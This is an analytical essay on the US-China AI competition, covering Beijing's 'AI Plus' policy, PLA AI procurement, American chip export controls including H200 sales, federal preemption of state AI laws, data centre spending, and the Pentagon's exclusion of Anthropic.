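The Chinese government's main AI policy focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Under the plan, adoption of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no target for superintelligence. President Xi Jinping had told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

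The actions of officials and companies are broadly consistent with this. The documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. DW describes a strategy of "good enough" open models, which are now common in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. But it may be getting harder to keep Chinese models cheap. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4, which scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $5.08 per task in December, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01.

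Some evidence points to a larger ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed, and English translations often hide the difference. Company founders are much clearer. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. Not all Chinese executives think they can get there first. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described similar caution across the industry.

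A secret government programme is possible, but a crash effort would be hard to hide because it would need an enormous number of chips in a few places. One of China's largest known AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nvidia makes that much compute in little more than a day. The drafted 2-trillion-yuan plan could eventually support such an effort, but it describes a nationwide network, an odd way to build a single giant model.

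The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 are harder to interpret. AsiaOne reported that month that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

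The draft export controls suggest that Beijing sees its best AI models as strategic assets, since it would have less reason to control the export of an ordinary industrial tool. The draft would also let officials delay the open release of an unusually powerful model. But its exemptions protect the open models through which China wins users abroad, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls may also be a bargaining chip or a response to American controls, and China could have any of these motives without planning to build superintelligence.

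### What the Chinese military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its tenders and contract awards, which gives outsiders an unusually direct view of its interests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied them for years. Its report *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and predictive maintenance.

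CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) used a much larger sample, 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes still won most often. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies or other suppliers from outside the traditional defence sector, and many of those were young firms. So the PLA, like the Pentagon, increasingly buys AI from the commercial market. No Chinese company has publicly demanded limits on what the military may do with its products, and doing so would be very risky.

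The PLA soon showed interest in language models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like Palantir's figures for Maven, these come from the system's developers.

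Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. A small model trained this way can run on modest hardware, perhaps on a vehicle or a ship. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, told Reuters that the hard part was teaching a model "the reasoning behind the answer", as quoted by TechRadar. A lab's usage policy offers almost no protection here, because once the researchers have the American model's answers, they never have to ask it to do anything military.

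All these studies are limited because the most sensitive contracts are secret, and because a tender or patent does not show that a system works or that soldiers use it. The American military used a language model in combat in Iran, but there is no public evidence that the PLA has done the same. The records are good evidence that the PLA wants AI for many of the same purposes as the Pentagon. They contain little about superintelligence, which an army cannot order from a contractor.

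### What the evidence means for the race

Supporters of the race have good evidence that the United States leads and that compute is one of its largest advantages, but much less that China is about to pull ahead. Kimi K3 came close in July, but it trailed badly in hacking and difficult mathematics, and the leading American companies had moved further ahead by December. But the American lead is about eight months, well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted for safety.

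Opponents of the race have good grounds for saying that Beijing's published policy is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. But Ó hÉigeartaigh goes too far in claiming that Americans "almost entirely" invented the picture of a Chinese drive to superintelligence, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have announced such goals themselves. A policy of spreading AI could also make China a military threat, because an army that puts adequate models into thousands of drones could be more dangerous than one that rarely uses its excellent model.

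Chinese leaders could also change their minds, particularly if American models began to threaten their nuclear deterrent, but they would then be short of chips. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Huawei could not supply a crash programme on an American scale before 2030, so Beijing would have to import or smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or take most of them from the factories and offices that "AI Plus" is meant to serve. American intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing any of these moves.

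## What the China argument changes in policy and investment

American officials and executives have cited competition with China to support both tighter and looser controls on chip exports, to oppose state AI laws, and to ask for public help with data centres. If that competition really drives these decisions, officials can be expected to protect the American lead even when that means giving up something else they want, such as a trade deal. They would probably drop the argument in such cases if they mostly use it to justify decisions made for other reasons.

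### Chip exports from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration imposed the first broad export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, saying they would slow China's military modernisation. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The race framing explains well why Washington accepted lost sales for American chipmakers while getting nothing from Beijing in return.

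Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. A year later the Commerce Department changed its performance test to restrict those too, and required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered most countries. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying others who accepted security conditions, according to the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

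By then Nvidia's main product for China was the H20, a chip it had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required an export licence for it, citing the risk that China would use it in supercomputers. In July it reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which is close to what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued. But Lutnick also linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

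| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could legally buy | Processing power (H20 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | About 2 |
| Early 2023 to autumn 2023 | H800, with slower connections between chips | Almost 7 |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1 |
| April to July 2025 | None of this class without a licence, and Commerce granted none | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 1 |
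| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | Almost 7 |

### The H200 and the rules now in force

After meeting President Xi in autumn 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy, so that the Commerce Department reviews each licence application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. An exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips. It may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

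The bureau said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Washington had given much the same reason for keeping such chips out of China. The two decisions were not strictly contradictory, because China still could not buy Nvidia's newer generation of chips, called Blackwell. But under this rule China could buy a better chip than it could at any time since the controls began.

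The change has other explanations. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the change followed months of lobbying by Huang, and that the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

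Neither side of the American debate had predicted the result. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Their combined computing power is about two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in all of 2026, if Epoch AI's estimates are right. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would be very unlikely to leave them there, but one that expected a long industrial contest might do so to protect the market for its own chips.

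The best evidence that trade sometimes comes first is a related rule, the Affiliates Rule. In September 2025 the Commerce Department used it to extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. Weeks later the department suspended the rule until November 2026. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The exchange may have been sensible, because American factories need rare earths, but Washington was still willing to trade away part of its export controls.

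On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang wrote that it took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

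The timing suggests that Washington will sometimes risk annoying Beijing, but the rule also followed a scandal. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." If Trump was right, concern for the trade truce delayed action against suspected smuggling, which a government would be very unlikely to tolerate if it thought chips would decide a race with China.

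Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. It also created a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The H200 rule remains in force even though Nvidia has stopped using it. China still cannot buy Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever the companies are located. The president can relax many of these controls without asking Congress, and members of both parties want to limit that power. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 3 December leaders in both chambers had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act,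 would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other measures under discussion would have the government track chips after export and press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften these provisions, Mills (2026) reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Congress therefore seems to act on the race framing more consistently than the president. This is easier for Congress, which does not have to negotiate with Xi about rare earths.

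### State laws and the federal bills

The administration has been more consistent in using China as a reason to override state AI laws. In November 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". His executive order the next month said that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous.

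The argument for this is reasonable, since fifty different sets of state testing rules could slow a lab down, and a start-up would find them harder to follow than Google would. But the companies have their own reasons to want fewer obligations and less risk of lawsuits. The leading state laws also require rather little. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much delay such duties cause. Chinese companies are regulated too, and Beijing requires many public chatbots to pass a security review before release.

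Congress has not been persuaded to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. The majority included Republicans who strongly support chip controls. Many legislators therefore evidently accept that there is a race with China, but not that it requires such a ban. An attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI take effect at the start of 2027.

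The federal bills of 2026 have not become law either. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse. It is hard to say how much the China argument has held these bills back, since Congress passes few ambitious bills on any subject.

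Trump's position changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force to study the risks. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

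The early November statement makes AI regulation conditional on competition with China instead of using China as a reason to reject all rules. Taken seriously, it would allow more regulation when the American lead is larger, as it was by then, or when China accepts the same limits. On the day he rejected robust regulation, Trump agreed with Xi on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The White House has not explained how far behind would be too far, so officials can use the condition to reject almost any rule they dislike.

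### Data centres, electricity and public money

On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. OpenAI said it would "secure American leadership in AI". Trump called China a competitor and promised emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. Private investors were to provide the money. OpenAI also had a business reason to want the project, since it was short of computing power and depended heavily on Microsoft's data centres. By September 2025 the partners had plans for more than $400 billion of the total, though a planned data centre still needs financing, chips and a power connection.

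The argument has had its most visible effect on permits. At a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and AMD asked for faster approvals. In July, on the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power lines that serve them. Huang told the Financial Times that November that China was "going to win the AI race", partly because of its cheaper energy, and then softened the remark. But Trump had also promised to cut permitting rules for oil and gas projects, so he might have issued a similar order without the China argument.

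Requests for money were less successful. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and electrical equipment. About a week later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the comment after criticism. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Sacks wanted America to win the AI race, but he did not think this depended on any one company.

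Companies also use China to argue against one another's interests. Nvidia's Huang said in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country". Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had argued the opposite to senators in December 2025, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Each position suits the company that takes it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the labs that would use them. But Anthropic has given up revenue from Chinese-owned companies, which makes its argument somewhat more credible.

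There is little systematic research on how much such language matters. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles fell. The articles predate ChatGPT, and the study measured what people wrote, which may have had no effect on budgets. A Gallup survey from spring 2025 found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, so politicians who cite China to argue against regulation are probably not just following voters.

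### The DeepSeek shock

Investors reacted to Chinese progress in January 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost for the model it was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres fell further, with Vistra losing 28 per cent.

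Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Investors seem to have feared that good models would need fewer chips. If they had expected America to respond to each Chinese advance by buying more chips, Nvidia's shares should have risen. Their concern was demand for chips and had little to do with competition between governments.

The technology companies did not cut their spending. By early February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced plans to spend about $320 billion in total that year, and they spent about $410 billion. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned national advantage on Meta's earnings call two days after the crash, saying the world's standard open model should be American. But executives mostly told investors that customers wanted more computing power than they could supply, and that cheaper AI would increase its use. Spending kept rising through 2026,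 whether the latest news made China seem close or far behind. This fits the commercial explanation better than the China one, although fear of falling behind an American competitor probably matters as much as customer demand.

### The military's share of the money

The Pentagon's four agreements of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. For 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October. That makes up to $740 billion, so the agreements come to

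$0.8 billion ÷ $740 billion ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Those four contracts are too small to justify building data centres on this scale, and the companies would hardly need to change their plans if the Pentagon cancelled all of them. This also explains why Anthropic could afford to refuse Hegseth's terms, and why he threatened its other business as well as its contract.

The comparison is rough. It measures the most the Pentagon might pay over more than one year against a single year's spending, which makes the military share look too big. It also leaves out differences between the companies. Google belongs to Alphabet, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are separate firms that rent or build much of their computing power elsewhere.

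Other omissions make the military share look too small. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms in one fiscal year, which would be about 0.8 per cent of the total. The Pentagon also has a cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion over several years, and nobody outside the government can add up the secret contracts. Even if all of this came to $20 billion a year, it would be less than 3 per cent of the total.

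The government influences investment far more through its other powers. A faster permit for a power line can be worth more to a data centre than a defence contract, and an export rule can open or close a market worth billions of dollars. Investors may also believe that the government would not let a leading lab fail while China was close behind, despite what Sacks said. That belief would lower borrowing costs, but the effect would not appear in any budget and its size is unknown.

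### Excluding a leading supplier during a race

Hegseth declared military AI a race on 9 January 2026. Seven weeks later, he moved to exclude one of the country's leading labs while the military was using that lab's model to prepare for a war. This decision is harder to reconcile with the race framing than any other in this period.

Some of those who objected had spent years working on competition with China. Co-signers of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) included Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, Saif Khan, who worked on chip controls under Biden, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. They argued mainly on legal grounds, accepting that the Pentagon needs strong powers over supply chains but saying Congress wanted "disciplined risk management", with exclusion only after officials found that milder measures would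 not work. They asked the court for a careful ruling that preserved those powers for lawful use.

The summary of their brief does not mention China, but the argument is relevant to it. The US government would need the same law to remove a Chinese supplier that really was planting hidden functions in military software. Judges and allies may be less willing to believe a finding against that supplier if officials have used the law to win a contract dispute with an American company.

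Other supporters of Anthropic made the competitive argument directly. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had warned that the blacklist could damage the whole American AI industry. Four associations wrote in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that treating an American company as a foreign adversary would "further embolden China's efforts" to export its own AI. They expected technology companies to reconsider whether government work was worth the risk.

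The Pentagon argues that a lead in AI is useful only if the military can use it. Hegseth's strategy treats delay as more dangerous than an imperfect model, and Michael said in February that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. On this view, a slightly weaker model without restrictions is more useful in a war than the best model with restrictions. Leigh Ann O'Neill was sharper in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, saying Anthropic wanted to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it".

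Sacks's argument about bailouts also supports the Pentagon's position. If other labs can replace a company that fails, they can probably replace one that the military excludes. The replacement of Claude supports this. The argument is weaker on timing, because a department worried about speed would normally arrange a replacement before dismissing the supplier.

The argument supports ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of other contractors' military systems, but not Hegseth's wider ban on military suppliers' dealings with Anthropic. That ban would have taken revenue from a leading American lab without giving the military any additional use of AI. Anthropic would have had less money for chips and research, which could only have helped its Chinese competitors. A wish to punish the company, or to deter other labs from setting limits, explains the ban much better than a wish to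 beat China does.

The trade associations' prediction has not come true so far, at least among large companies. Several of them joined the May agreements for classified networks two months after the exclusion. Smaller firms that quietly decide not to bid for military work would be much harder to count.
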